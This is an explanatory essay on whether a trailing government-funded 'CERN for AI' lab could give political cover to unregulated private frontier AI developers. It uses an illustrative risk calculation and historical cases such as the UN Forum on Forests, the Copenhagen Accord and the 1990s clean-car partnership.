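# Could a trailing public AI lab give cover to unregulated private AI development?

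## How a trailing public lab could shield private developers from regulation

A public AI lab is a laboratory, founded and at least partly funded by governments, that builds or studies advanced artificial intelligence. The most capable models come from elsewhere, mainly from private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers that train the most capable models at a given time are called frontier developers. A government that wants some control over the technology can pass binding rules for them, such as requiring a licence to train or release certain models, capping the computation they use, or requiring them to open their models to outside inspectors. It can also join with other governments to build a lab. Supporters often call such a lab a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory that twelve European countries founded in 1954 because none of them could have built it alone.

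Critics fear that the lab could take the place of regulation. A trailing lab, whose best models are clearly less capable than those of the frontier developers, does not control the models that carry most of the danger. But it is large and expensive, and ministers can point to it when asked what they are doing about AI. The lab could then provide legitimacy cover, which is when a visible institution makes inaction on the real source of a risk look like action. This worry became less hypothetical on December 2, 2026, when the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced a public-private initiative for European AI research.

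### What people mean by a CERN for AI

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly proposed a CERN for AI at a Geneva summit in 2017. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *CERN for AI* (2025), which announces a debate on the idea, still calls it ambiguous. It asks whether such a body should train frontier models, build socially useful applications or do fundamental research, and whether it should be a building, a network or a fund. Rüland's *How to lobby for large international science projects* finds "multiple, and in part clashing, visions" and refers readers to a detailed catalogue in *CERN for AI* (2024) by Kevin Kohler, who works on technology policy at the Simon Institute. Whether a public lab could give private developers cover depends mainly on whether it builds models and whether the companies carry on as before, which leaves roughly three designs.

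One approach is a merger. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage proposes combining frontier AI efforts into a single project that is highly secure and open to scrutiny. A merger controls the risk only if nobody dangerous stays outside it, so the strictest versions add a ban. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* briefly describes one such scheme, called MAGIC, in which one international lab would do the high-risk research while a global moratorium stopped everyone else from creating AIs above a set amount of computing power. Such a lab would not trail private developers, because none could lawfully get ahead of it.

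Most European proposals are for a new lab that would build models alongside the existing companies. *CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank International Centre for Future Generations, asks for €30–35 billion over three years to buy competitive computing power for a lab whose core mission would be trustworthy AI. The think tank's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* also argues that an institute with world-leading trustworthy models could win the EU a multi-trillion-euro share of the market. CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories founded in 2018, has lobbied for a version that its founding members began to advocate in 2017. Rüland describes this version as a publicly funded central hub with a network of research clusters around it, which would work on every aspect of AI and keep close links to industry. A rival group of researchers, now known as ELLIS, wanted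 a distributed network modelled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. Its members objected that AI computing, unlike a particle collider, does not have to be in one place.

The remaining design is a centre for safety research. Marcus, in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance*, favours "a CERN for AI safety". Chatham House, the London think tank, examined this version shortly after the EU settled its AI Act. Such a centre would need its own data centres. To study frontier models, it would also need privileged access to them and their datasets. It would be a customer of the frontier developers, or perhaps their inspector, rather than a competitor.

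Loose use of the label "CERN for AI" can mislead people. Wright, in a 2023 course project on AI governance, found it unclear whether some of the proposals aimed at safety or at capabilities, and warned that the analogy could give people a "false sense" that they know how to set up an organisation equal to the problem. Hoos and Irgens, who sit on CAIRNE's board, write that the European Commission took a term thousands of scientists had been using and applied it to a series of supercomputers and a bundle of research grants, neither of which resembles CERN. They credit CERN's success to several features: a treaty, independence from industry and from any single government, a council that seats scientists beside political delegates, funding that outlasts electoral cycles, one physical site, and a steady exchange of people with the member countries. These features suit a research laboratory, but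 none gives it authority over anyone outside, so even a CERN for AI that had all of them would leave the frontier developers as free as they were before.

### The argument, premise by premise

Stated in full, the worry runs as follows.

1. The lab is visible. It has a name, a budget and an opening ceremony.
2. The lab trails the frontier developers, so it cannot control the risk that their models create.
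3. Governments and voters count the lab as action on that risk.
4. Because they do, pressure for binding rules on frontier developers falls, and a rule that would otherwise have passed gets dropped, weakened or delayed. The name for this is displacement.
5. The lost rule would have reduced risk by more than the lab does, so total risk ends higher than it would have been with no lab at all.

A public lab would be visible, because seeking tens of billions of euros from a group of governments attracts publicity long before the lab opens. Rüland found that CAIRNE lobbied members of the European Parliament, wrote "countless" opinion pieces and ran dedicated events until the idea reached the president of the Commission.

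Whether the lab must trail is more contested. A safety centre probably would, because of its purpose. Chatham House thinks a body devoted to safer systems and public goods would be unlikely to control the most capable models. For a lab that builds models, the answer depends on money and talent, and opinions differ. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) holds that a partnership of "bridge powers" could feasibly produce frontier models. But in a reader's comment on the newsletter Silicon Continent, someone who co-wrote an earlier CERN for AI piece says they have given up on a publicly funded effort to compete directly at the frontier, though they still want Europe to build more computing capacity.

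The argument does not strictly require the public lab to trail. Even if the Oxford group is right and the lab draws level with the best companies, those companies would remain unregulated, and one more organisation would be training dangerous models. A leading lab could gain informal influence by setting an example of caution that customers notice, hiring people away, or giving its member governments something to bargain with. A trailing lab would have much less of this influence, but neither lab would have authority over private developers.

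The claim that people will count the lab as action *on risk* looks shakier. When the Commission used the CERN label, it took credit for something its own scientists say it hasn't delivered, but the credit was for helping Europe catch up. CAIRNE's two founding arguments were that European research is fragmented and that Europe lacks the hardware to keep pace with the United States and China. Neither concerns catastrophic risk. Voters who see the lab as industrial policy, like support for aircraft or microchips, will not take it for a safety measure, and a minister who cites it as one will sound odd. A lab promoted on safety grounds should therefore give private developers the most cover, which is awkward for the people with the best intentions. Chatham House makes a similar point when it warns that inflated expectations of what a CERN-like body can do for AI governance could backfire.

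A public lab could reduce pressure for regulation in three ways. People who wanted the government to act on AI may be satisfied that it has. Work on the lab's founding treaty could also take legislative time, and the attention of the few officials who understand AI, away from a licensing bill. And a government that owns a lab has become a developer, so a strict rule would bind its own project. At least the second of these has some support in policy writing. Chatham House writes that concentrating on technical fixes to models "could prove a distraction" from regulation, accountability and public engagement. Frazier takes the opposite side but also treats research and regulation as competing priorities. In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, he argues for putting research first and faults a 2024 roadmap from a group of US senators for supporting innovation through regulation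 when it should have funded research into AI's risks.

Rüland cites a 2021 news report whose headline pairs a call for a CERN for AI with warnings to the European Parliament that over-regulation might kill the sector. The pairing is only suggestive. Several members of the same parliament took up the CERN idea during deliberations on the AI Act, and the Act passed. But the lab was only a proposal then, so the episode doesn't show how a finished one would have affected the vote.

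### Red lines before laboratories

In 2026 one of the drafters of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for binding international limits on AI, called the CERN idea a distraction. The drafter argued that the politically realistic version, a new lab that tries to catch up, would do little for safety. A pause combined with a merger of all the leading companies would help, but the drafter considered it unrealistic because the heads of those companies won't fold their projects into one. The drafter instead favored an international treaty that sets red lines now, followed by an inspection body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. This argument rests on the stated premise that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. Anyone who thinks the main gap is technical knowledge, and that nobody yet knows what a safe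 frontier model would look like, still has a reason to want the lab.

Calling a public lab a distraction is a milder charge than calling it legitimacy cover, because a distraction uses up effort that could have gone elsewhere, while cover makes rules less likely to pass. The same critic would back a merger if it came with a credible offer of a pause, so the objection is to a lab on its own.

The proposal to reach an agreement first and create an institution second relies on precedents that only partly support it. The EU did pass its AI Act before settling every technical threshold, and set up an office to deal with them afterwards. But the IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose limits it now verifies. Ozone protection began with the 1985 Vienna Convention, which set no binding cuts; those came two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Both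 cases look more like weak arrangements that became stricter than red lines set at the outset.

The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* summarises a plan by Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, for a monitoring agency and a public lab that would reinforce each other. The agency would verify how countries use computing power, and only countries that signed a verifiable commitment to safe practices could import enough chips to accumulate much of it. The lab, a CERN for AI, would then centralise frontier work in a joint scientific project. Pairing a public lab with binding rules on private developers largely answers the concern that the lab would give them cover, provided both are put in place. If the lab opens but the chip rule is delayed, the lab could provide the cover critics described.

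### What a trailing lab can still do

Defenders of a modest public lab needn't claim that it will control the frontier.

One argument for a trailing public lab is that it trains regulators. An official who has helped to train a large model, even an outdated one, knows what records such a project produces and where a developer might make a test result look better than it is. Governments have trouble hiring such people because the companies employ most of them. Chatham House reports hopes that a public institute would become a hub of expertise outside the private sector and give academics and students an alternative to joining a large technology firm; Holger Hoos has called it a "beacon" for talent. In the same analysis, Chatham House cautions that being "behind the curve" may put off some of the people the lab most needs, and that researchers who move there will be further from the leading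 companies, where they might have noticed trouble early.

They can also say that the public lab publishes safety research. Chatham House lists benchmarks for model robustness, auditing tools and datasets for detecting harmful bias among the things that for-profit companies might undersupply. A trailing lab may still be able to do interpretability research, which tries to work out what goes on inside a model, because this may not require the latest one. Other safety work suffers badly from the lag, because a commercial lab that discovers a safety problem in a new system may publish late, or keep the finding to itself where no law obliges it to share. If the public lab finds a fix, it can only recommend that companies adopt it.

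A third defence is that the lab gives the public an alternative, which would lessen dependence on a handful of companies and some of the political influence they gain from it. A government whose hospitals and tax offices run on two or three foreign companies' models has to consider that those companies might respond to a strict law by withdrawing. With a substitute, even a poorer one, it can regulate more firmly. How much more firmly depends on how much poorer the substitute is, so a lab that trails by a wide margin helps little.

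Chatham House concludes that a CERN for AI is one credible model for parts of safety research, but not a replacement for regulation. That doesn't settle whether the lab would make regulation less likely. Among the defences of the lab, published research lowers risk whether or not regulation follows, while trained officials and an alternative supplier could change how likely regulation is.

### A break-even calculation

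A public lab may prevent some regulation of private developers, and it would have to do enough good to make up for that loss. The numbers below are invented and only show how the amount of good required can change.

Say the chance of an AI catastrophe over some period is 10% if frontier developers stay unbound, and 4% if binding rules are in force. Let *p* be the probability that rules get adopted. The expected risk, in percent, is

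4*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 6*p*.

Without a lab, rules have an even chance, so *p* is 0.5 and the expected risk is 7.0%. If opening a lab eases the pressure to regulate and lowers *p* to 0.4, the expected risk rises to 7.6%. To break even, the lab would have to remove 0.6 percentage points of risk by other means, or about 8% of the remaining risk. That is a lot to expect from research that frontier developers are free to ignore.

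The formula is just as willing to run in the lab's favour.

| Chance of binding rules once the lab exists (invented) | Expected risk | What the lab's other work must do to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 8.2% | remove 1.2 points |
| 40% | 7.6% | remove 0.6 points |
| 50% (no effect on rules) | 7.0% | nothing |
| 60% | 6.4% | nothing; it could add 0.6 points and still break even |
| 70% | 5.8% | nothing; it could add 1.2 points and still break even |

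If trained officials and a public alternative raise the chance of rules to 60%, the lab is worthwhile even before it publishes any papers.

The kind of benefit matters as well as its size, because better inspectors reduce risk only if there are rules to enforce. Suppose the lab lowers the chance of rules to 40%, but its former staff become good inspectors, which cuts risk under rules from 4% to 3%. Expected risk is then 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 10 = 7.2%, compared with 7.0% without the lab. Risk under rules would have to fall to 2.5% for the lab to leave expected risk unchanged.

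The effect also depends heavily on how good the rules would have been. If any law that could realistically pass would only bring risk down from 10% to 8%, the same ten-point fall in its chances adds 0.2 points of risk, which a competent safety centre might well offset. Displacement should therefore most worry people who think strong rules are within reach, while those who expect only weak ones can be fairly relaxed about the lab.

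Someone who has no idea which way the lab will push, and gives equal odds to a ten-point rise and a ten-point fall, gets 7.0%, the same as with no lab. If the fall is twice as likely as the rise, the figure is 7.2%. Those odds have to come from what earlier institutions did to the rules that people were demanding at the time.

### Four possibilities and four tests

An earlier institution, or a future lab, could be a deliberate decoy that its founders set up to avoid rules. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov uses the term "empty institution" for an international body whose rules exclude making or carrying out regulatory policy, and a charter with such a clause is about the best written evidence of a decoy one could hope to find. The founders could also be sincere and displace regulation unintentionally, if they wanted both a lab and rules but the lab was easier to create and the rules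 lost their sponsors. Or the institution could be a harmless side project. The original CERN probably belongs in this group, since its purpose, in words that Wright quotes, was nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", which nobody was likely to mistake for a way of controlling the bomb.

Finally, it may be a first step towards rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines national regulation with international inspection, a treaty and a US-led allied partnership, and uses access to advanced chips as a key incentive for countries to join. This may take "years or decades" to build, but on this view progress is incremental and governments have already taken the first steps. That may be right, but defenders of an ineffective institution could still make the same argument after ten years.

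Four questions help to tell these apart.

1. Did founders or supporters present the body as the answer to the risk?
2. Did the body displace a binding rule?
3. Did any binding rule reach the source of the risk while the body was at work?
4. Did binding rules follow later?

The tests typically give the same answers for a decoy and an unintended displacement: yes, yes, no, and then no or very late. They don't measure motive, which doesn't change the level of risk but does affect the remedy, because a sincere founder will usually accept pairing, while the builder of a decoy will find reasons to refuse it. For a harmless side project, the answer on displacement is no, and generally the answer on presentation is too. A lab that is a first step may do badly on every test for years before the last answer changes.

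Displacement is the hardest of the four to establish. If a bill fails in the same year a public lab opens, it may have failed anyway. Better evidence would be a specific draft that had a sponsor and some chance of passing, and that people with a vote on it dropped or softened, giving the new lab as their reason. If no rule was ever likely, the lab displaced nothing, even if it had little substance itself.

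A public body can get credit for later rules that it did not cause, since an accident or a change of government can also lead to rules. A claim that the body led to them needs evidence of its work in the result, such as its measurements in the treaty text or its former staff among the inspectors. Any test of whether rules followed should also specify when to judge the body. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed eleven years after the IAEA was founded, so anyone applying the test in 1965 would have judged the agency a failure.

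## The UN Forum on Forests and the Copenhagen Accord

Some of the best-documented cases of governments founding an institution instead of making a rule come from environmental diplomacy, largely because Radoslav Dimitrov attended the negotiations. Dimitrov, who teaches at Western University in Canada, has taken part in UN environmental negotiations since 1999 and took a formal role in the European Union's climate delegation in 2009. His 2019 study of empty institutions draws on 21 negotiating rounds he attended over ten years and on interviews with 44 diplomats and policymakers from 24 countries. It covers the UN Forum on Forests, the Copenhagen Accord on climate change and the UN Commission on Sustainable Development.

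In The Ecopolitics Podcast's *Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics* (2021), he describes empty institutions as documents that "look like policy agreements" but were deliberately designed to deliver no policy. Weak enforcement alone doesn't make an institution empty. He points out that hardly any environmental treaty punishes a country that breaks it, yet most countries keep their promises anyway. An empty institution contains no promises to keep, and the hard part is proving that its founders intended this.

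### How ten years of forest talks ended in a forum

In 1990 the G7 governments called for a global forest convention by 1992. At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments settled for a statement of principles whose official title begins "Non-legally Binding". Three years later the Commission on Sustainable Development set up a panel to continue the discussion. According to *Summary report, 11–23 June 2001* (2001) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that reports on environmental talks, the panel negotiated some 150 proposals for action in two years but could not agree on finance, trade, or whether to start negotiating a convention. A successor body met four times between October 1997 and February 2000 and added about 120 proposals, bringing the total to around 270, but there was still no decision to begin treaty talks.

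According to Dimitrov, Canada and the European Union wanted a strong binding treaty, while the United States and Brazil led a coalition against one that most developing countries joined. With time running out, he recalls, the American delegation made a speech about the value of forests and proposed a permanent organisation solely for non-binding discussion of them. He says everybody else disliked the idea because such discussions were unlikely to produce anything, but eventually gave in.

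On 4 February 2000, the co-chairs proposed in a draft a permanent body called the UN Forest Council, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 4 February 2000* (2000). A week later, the delegates agreed on a more modest one, a forum. The UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) founded it on 18 October 2000 with a resolution that members adopted without a vote, according to ECOSOC's *Report on the 4th session of the Intergovernmental Forum on Forests* (2000).

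### What the mandate left out

Dimitrov followed the drafting of the Forum's mandate, which countries negotiated word by word. He told The Ecopolitics Podcast that the countries made sure the Forum could not make forest policy, implement it at any level, or fund policies made by others.

The resolution states this less plainly. FAO (2001), the UN's food and agriculture agency, reproduced long passages of it for delegates, and they seem ambitious on a quick reading. The six listed functions include providing a forum for "continued policy development and dialogue", mobilising money, and monitoring progress. These functions belong to a wider "international arrangement on forests", which joins the Forum to a partnership of existing agencies. Dimitrov locates the Forum's own mandate in a single sub-paragraph, under which it is to "seek ways and means of strengthening synergies" in developing and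 implementing policy.

His reading is a little too strict. Monitoring is a real function, because a body that publishes how countries are doing can embarrass them. But the monitoring depends on reports from governments and international organisations, and its only result is that the Forum will "consider future actions needed". The verbs throughout are "facilitate", "promote", "foster" and "enhance", none of which would have produced policy, so there was no need for a clause forbidding it.

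Supporters of a treaty did get one opening. Within five years the Forum was to consider "the parameters of a mandate for developing a legal framework" on forests, with a view to recommending them to its parent council and through it to the General Assembly. This was several steps short of a treaty negotiation, but it was easy to misread. In November 2000 India Environment Portal's news item *United Nations* (2000) reported that the Forum "will develop a legal framework for managing all types of forests".

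When the Forum first met, in June 2001, the EU, Switzerland and Canada wanted the preamble of its work programme to mention that clause. China and Brazil objected, and the final preamble leaves it out. The question did reach the 2005 agenda (United Nations, 2005), but delegates agreed only to four global goals and, in principle, to negotiate terms for a voluntary code at some future date. In 2007 they adopted a "non-legally binding instrument". In 2015 they decided to rename it the "UN Forest Instrument", which removed "non-legally binding" from the title but did not change its legal status.

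The Forum still meets, and its 21st session drew about 400 people to New York, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–15 May 2026* (2026). The secretariat told them that the world's forest area had shrunk by 40 million hectares in ten years, and that sustainable forest management received $84 billion in 2023 but needs $300 billion a year. The Forum has taken on some practical work since 2000, including a network that has helped 39 countries with forest finance. Voluntary contributions to its trust fund have fallen since 2024, just as governments added to its tasks.

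### The accord that persuaded nobody

Climate negotiators had hoped to use the December 2009 Copenhagen summit to finish a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding emission targets for rich countries. They gave up on a legally binding text before the summit opened. In mid-November, leaders meeting in Singapore backed a Danish plan for a "politically binding" agreement, with a legal treaty to follow later. Dimitrov says that states had agreed in advance to impose no obligations on anyone, and that the Copenhagen Accord was meant to give the public the impression that they were agreeing on something.

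The Accord included a goal of keeping warming below two degrees, a promise of money for poorer countries, and blank tables in which governments could later enter their own targets. UN climate decisions require consensus, and several countries objected, so the conference only "took note" of the text instead of adopting it. Campaigners and much of the press immediately called the summit a failure. Dimitrov's study counts Copenhagen as a failed attempt at a decoy, because a decoy has to be mistaken for the real thing. That fits the events better than his less careful claim on the podcast that the name alone could "easily fool any concerned citizen".

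The Accord was arguably not empty. In the same interview, Dimitrov praises the agreements governments reached at Cancún a year later as "very substantive", and those agreements wrote much of the Accord's content into formal UN decisions. If the Cancún agreements contained policy, the Accord can't have been completely empty. It seems more like a weak deal that its drafters oversold.

Governments created the Commission on Sustainable Development after the Rio summit to follow up on their promises there. It met for two decades and could review and recommend, but not bind anyone. A new forum replaced it in 2013. The Commission also set up the 1995 forest panel, and so helped produce another body without binding powers.

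### An excuse and a disguise

Dimitrov thinks governments use empty institutions to hide failed negotiations. If the forest talks had ended with nothing, he argues, the public and campaign groups would have known and kept pushing. Creating the Forum gave delegates a result to report. The Indian news item is a small piece of evidence that some readers took the result for more than it was, and the 2015 renaming also suggests this. UN Web TV's *United Nations Forum on Forests (UNFF)* lists "the first UN Forest Instrument in 2007" among the Forum's milestones, with nothing to tell viewers that the instrument isn't binding. Copenhagen is evidence that an attempt to hide a failed negotiation can itself fail completely when enough people are watching.

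He also thinks that an empty institution neutralises later pressure for policy, because states can reply that they have "already established something". An exchange at the Forum's first session shows how this can work. The Global Forest Policy Project, a campaign group, reminded delegates that at a recent meeting of the International Tropical Timber Organization, Malaysia and Brazil had said the Forum was the right place to deal with illegal logging. Brazil answered that countries must address their difficulties in enforcing forest law before anyone could discuss illegal logging, and Malaysia said that controlling it depended on factors outside national governments and the forestry sector. The two governments had used the Forum to keep the subject out of the timber organization and then declined to take it up in the Forum.

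That shows governments using the institution as an excuse, but it is much harder to show that the excuse worked. The earlier rounds of talks had not fooled campaigners. In January 2000, the World Rainforest Movement's *Bulletin Issue 30* (2000) printed a statement in which non-governmental and indigenous groups called governments "either unwilling or unable" to act on the worst forest problems. They complained that governments had not carried out the panel's proposals, so a new forum for discussing those proposals was unlikely to satisfy them. Interviews with diplomats can reveal what the diplomats hoped the public would believe, but they are poor evidence of what the public believed or how hard it would have pushed for action without the forum.

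### What else could explain the Forum

Motives are difficult to establish, even for an insider. Dimitrov says most people who attend negotiations are "likely to actually remain blind as to what is truly happening", because the real bargaining goes on in small rooms and diplomats themselves lack complete information. He declines to call the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change clearly empty, since many of the governments involved seriously wanted strong policy, but he thinks countries such as Saudi Arabia or Russia could still use it as an excuse.

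His account of American motives needs some caution too, because he later joined the delegation of the side that lost. It also doesn't entirely fit the record of the 2001 session, where the United States joined Canada, Russia, Poland, Hungary and Switzerland in proposing that the fifth session produce a recommendation on the parameters of a legal framework. That proposal would be odd if the United States had designed a decoy, although supporting a discussion four years away committed it to little.

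Dimitrov's earlier article, *Hostage to Norms* (2005), gave an explanation that relies less on cunning. It argued that a global norm of environmental multilateralism stops states from walking away from failed talks, so governments that cannot agree create a place to keep meeting. The article still allowed for decoys, saying that states sometimes design institutions to pre-empt governance. But the norm could explain much of what happened in February 2000 even if every delegate had been sincere.

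Disagreement over money could also partly explain why there was no treaty. At the first session, developing countries wanted finance, technology transfer and trade on the agenda every year, but the EU and the United States opposed this. Canada, one of the treaty's main champions, did not want the preamble to mention finance. Governments that wanted poorer countries to accept binding limits on the use of their forests, but would not discuss paying for it, were unlikely to get a treaty, whether or not the United States was plotting to prevent one.

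Forest scholars still disagree about the Forum's value. *The performance of global forest governance* (Arts, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2024) compares three research programmes. Researchers in one of them adopt Dimitrov's reading of the Forum as "a sort of decoy" and ask who benefits. The beneficiaries they identify include the forestry industry, which gains from the absence of regulation, and government departments, which get steady budgets and staff for attending meetings. These departments would have a reason to keep the Forum going even if nobody had designed it to deceive.

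According to a rival programme in the same article, global forest governance has achieved "small wins". The main example is participatory forest management, which gives local people a share in running forests and covers about 600 million hectares. Roughly three-quarters of the available environmental assessments, and about half of the social and economic ones, report a more or less positive effect. These gains came through ideas, social norms, knowledge and finance rather than formal rules, because no binding forest agreement exists. This is the best argument that a forum without powers can be worth having. But the Forum's share of the credit is unclear, because its 2007 instrument is one of several texts that promoted the practice, alongside the Rio Declaration and the UN declaration on indigenous peoples' rights. Arts and colleagues also note that local elites often capture the benefits.

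Later writers have applied Dimitrov's term more broadly. An essay in The Cairo Review (2023) uses it for the UN climate conferences as a whole, arguing that they have failed to prevent dangerous warming. Dimitrov uses the term more narrowly and declines to apply it to the Paris Agreement. If "empty" just means "disappointing", it describes most of international law and no longer helps identify decoys.

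### The four tests applied

The Forum's founders presented it as an answer to deforestation. Its first chairman described it as the most concrete institutional legacy of Agenda 21, the action plan from Rio. Twenty-six years after the Forum was founded, there is still no binding global rule on deforestation. The closest equivalents are rules that importers have adopted on their own, such as the EU's 2010 regulation against illegally logged timber, which was binding under European law.

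The claim that the Forum displaced a treaty is the weak point. By Dimitrov's account, the United States and Brazil had already defeated the treaty when the Americans proposed the Forum. Most developing countries opposed a convention, and delegates had never agreed even to start negotiating one, so the Forum did not displace it. It may plausibly have displaced a second attempt, or a treaty among willing countries, but nobody can identify a draft that would have passed.

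Copenhagen is also not a clear case of displacement, because leaders postponed the binding treaty first and then wrote the Accord to fill the gap. But it was followed by much stronger rules than the Forum was. Six years later governments concluded the Paris Agreement, which lets each country choose its own climate policy but obliges it to have one and to make it more ambitious every five years. The contrast with forests fits Dimitrov's theory fairly well, since pressure continued after the climate decoy publicly failed and led to a partly binding treaty, while no such treaty followed the forest decoy, which held. Two cases are weak evidence, especially as climate change has had far more public attention than forest law throughout. The Commission on Sustainable Development adds little because it had no particular treaty to displace.

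### Does the idea fit a laboratory?

Read literally, Dimitrov's definition would cover even CERN, which has no regulatory role. The lack of a regulatory mandate is therefore weak evidence that a public AI lab is meant as cover. Its sponsors and the context in which governments announce it matter more. The strongest evidence against the Forum is that the country proposing it had spent years working against the treaty. Most of the people now asking for a CERN for AI have no such history. The comparison would be much closer if governments that had blocked a licensing law suddenly became enthusiastic about a lab.

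A public AI lab founded before any serious attempt at a treaty could not hide a failed negotiation, because there would not have been one. It could still serve later as an excuse for leaving private development unregulated, and its research would make it more useful for this than the Forum was. A close reading of the Forum's mandate shows how little it permits, whereas a lab would publish papers and train models that a minister could praise truthfully. The closer historical parallel may be a body with its own technical projects, like the Asia-Pacific climate partnership that six governments launched in 2006.

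The research also gives a lab a defence that the Forum lacks, because AI safety may well be short of knowledge and forest diplomats were not. They had some 270 proposals by 2000, and at the 2026 session the president of the Forum's parent council told them "We know the solutions".

Dimitrov, however, argues that ozone treaties succeeded partly because governments knew which few industries they had to regulate and could easily check on them, whereas climate change involves nearly everything a society does. Frontier AI comes from a small number of companies, so it looks more like ozone in that respect. If binding rules are much more feasible for AI than for forests, a public lab that displaced them would do more damage than the Forum did.

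Once a lab is running, the warning sign would be a minister who, when asked about a stalled licensing bill, says the lab is the proper place to deal with the problem. Brazil and Malaysia gave the same kind of answer about illegal logging.

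## Clean-car research and the Asia-Pacific climate partnership

A public AI lab is more like programmes that did real engineering than like the UN Forum on Forests. Critics accused an American car research programme of the 1990s of being a substitute for stricter fuel economy standards. In the next decade, critics made a similar accusation against the Asia-Pacific climate partnership, whose founders included the United States and Australia, both of which had rejected the Kyoto Protocol.

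### A family car that would go 80 miles on a gallon

On 29 September 1993 President Clinton and the heads of General Motors, Ford and Chrysler announced what became the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles (PNGV). The Congressional Research Service's *The Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles* (2003) lists three goals: better manufacturing, quick use of new technology in ordinary cars, and a prototype family sedan with up to three times the fuel economy of 1994 models, which averaged 26.6 miles per gallon (mpg). The third goal, about 80 mpg, got most of the attention. The car had to seat up to six people and cost no more to buy or run than an existing sedan. The companies were to show concept cars by 2000 and, by 2004, production prototypes that a factory could economically build within a few years, but they had no obligation to sell any.

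The programme had no budget of its own. At the launch, officials said they wanted to spend existing money "smarter" rather than add new money, according to the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official* (1993). Congress's auditors estimated in GAO's *Cooperative Research* (2000) that five agencies spent about $1.25 billion on related research in fiscal years 1995 to 1999. They warned that this might overstate the support, because 45% of the money went to work that was only loosely relevant or that the partnership did not coordinate. The rest comes to about $690 million, or $140 million a year. That fits reasonably well with the $814 million that DieselNet's *NRC issues 7th independent review of the PNGV program* (2001) gave a year later for total government spending.

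The figures for private spending are less certain. The industry put its spending on PNGV and related research at about $800 million a year. The companies told GAO they had spent about $980 million on related work in 1999, but much of this was proprietary research that they kept out of the partnership.

All three companies had shown concept cars by March 2000. DaimlerChrysler's reached 72 mpg but would have cost about $7,500 more than the company's ordinary family sedan. General Motors' Precept reached 80 mpg, which Clinton (2000) called an "extraordinary achievement" in *Statement on the General Motors Announcement on Hybrid Vehicle Fuel Economy*. General Motors considered the car's lightweight materials too expensive for production. Industry representatives told GAO they saw no American market for such a car while petrol was cheap and buyers wanted vans and sport utility vehicles (SUVs).

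The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the programme seven times. In 2001 it concluded that the companies would probably miss the 2004 target for an affordable 80-mpg sedan. Its reviewers took the programme's goals as given. Daniel Sperling, a transport researcher who wrote about PNGV in Access Magazine, thinks this implicitly endorsed the programme's design. Congress could learn from the reviewers' reports whether the research was on schedule, but not whether a stricter standard would have saved more fuel.

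PNGV may have had its largest effect on companies outside it. Toyota unveiled a mass-produced hybrid, the Prius, in December 1997, and Honda followed. Sperling reports that many European and Japanese executives admitted they had seen PNGV as a threat and had invested more in new engines because of it. Ford and General Motors then announced hybrids of their own. This was a lucky result for fuel economy, but if a public AI lab alarmed its private rivals in the same way, they might develop dangerous models sooner.

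### Fuel economy standards stand still

A 1975 law requires the vehicles that each manufacturer sells in the United States to meet an average fuel economy, known as the CAFE standard. According to *Automobile and Light Truck Fuel Economy* (Bamberger 2003), the standard for passenger cars was 27.5 mpg in both model years 1990 and 2007. The standard for light trucks, which include SUVs and minivans, rose from 20.4 mpg in 1993 to 20.7 in 1996 and then stayed there through 2004. Meanwhile, light trucks' share of new vehicle sales rose from about 20% in 1976 to just over 50% in 2001, so average fuel economy could fall even while every manufacturer obeyed the law.

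In 1991, before PNGV existed, a proposal for much higher car standards failed. It was so contentious that it helped keep an energy bill off the Senate floor.

The next attempt came from the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It had usually set truck standards only 18 months ahead, which left it little choice but to ratify what manufacturers already planned. In April 1994, seven months after the PNGV launch, it asked for comments on standards for model years 1998 to 2006, which would have given it time to demand more. Republicans won control of Congress that November, and the following year Congress stopped the work with a rider, a clause added to the transport spending bill. According to a legal note by GAO, the rider barred the agency from using its funds to "prepare, propose, or promulgate" any standard that differed from those it had already issued.

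Congress renewed the rider every year until 2001, when a House committee left it out for the first time in six years, as Work Truck's *Congress Looks at Revising CAFE Mileage Standards* (2001) reported. Opponents had tried to end it in September 1999, but the Senate rejected their resolution by 55 votes to 40.

The freeze probably prevented large fuel savings. During the 1999 debate, Senator Dianne Feinstein said that holding SUVs to the car standard would save a million barrels of oil a day. In 2001, a National Academy of Sciences study concluded that the fuel economy of light trucks could improve by more than 40% over 10 to 15 years, at a cost that owners would recover over the life of the vehicle.

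### Research in reply to questions about rules

In *Remarks Announcing the Clean Car Initiative*, Clinton (1993) promised that the government would "in no way abdicate its responsibility" for near-term improvements in fuel economy. He also said he wanted a vehicle that "lets us scrap a lot of the regulation in place today". These statements are compatible if the rules stay until the car arrives. But the car was at least ten years away, and no company had to build it.

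Clinton had campaigned on a goal of 40 mpg by 2000, and at the briefing that followed the agreement, reporters asked several times whether he still supported it. An official replied that the agreement "is not about CAFE" and that near-term changes were "still under consideration". Another official described the aim as replacing "lawyers with engineers" and confrontation with cooperation.

A draft set of answers for the launch, *Q's and A's on CAFE*, survives on an unofficial website and may not match what officials finally used. It said the agreement left the commitment to better fuel economy "unaffected". For questions about the campaign promise of 40 mpg by 2000 and 45 mpg by 2015, it proposed replying that 45 mpg "could look insignificant by 2015" if the research succeeded. A note to reviewers recommended saying nothing specific about the coming climate plan, because details would move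 attention from the clean car to a debate about "what specific increases should be sought" in fuel-economy standards.

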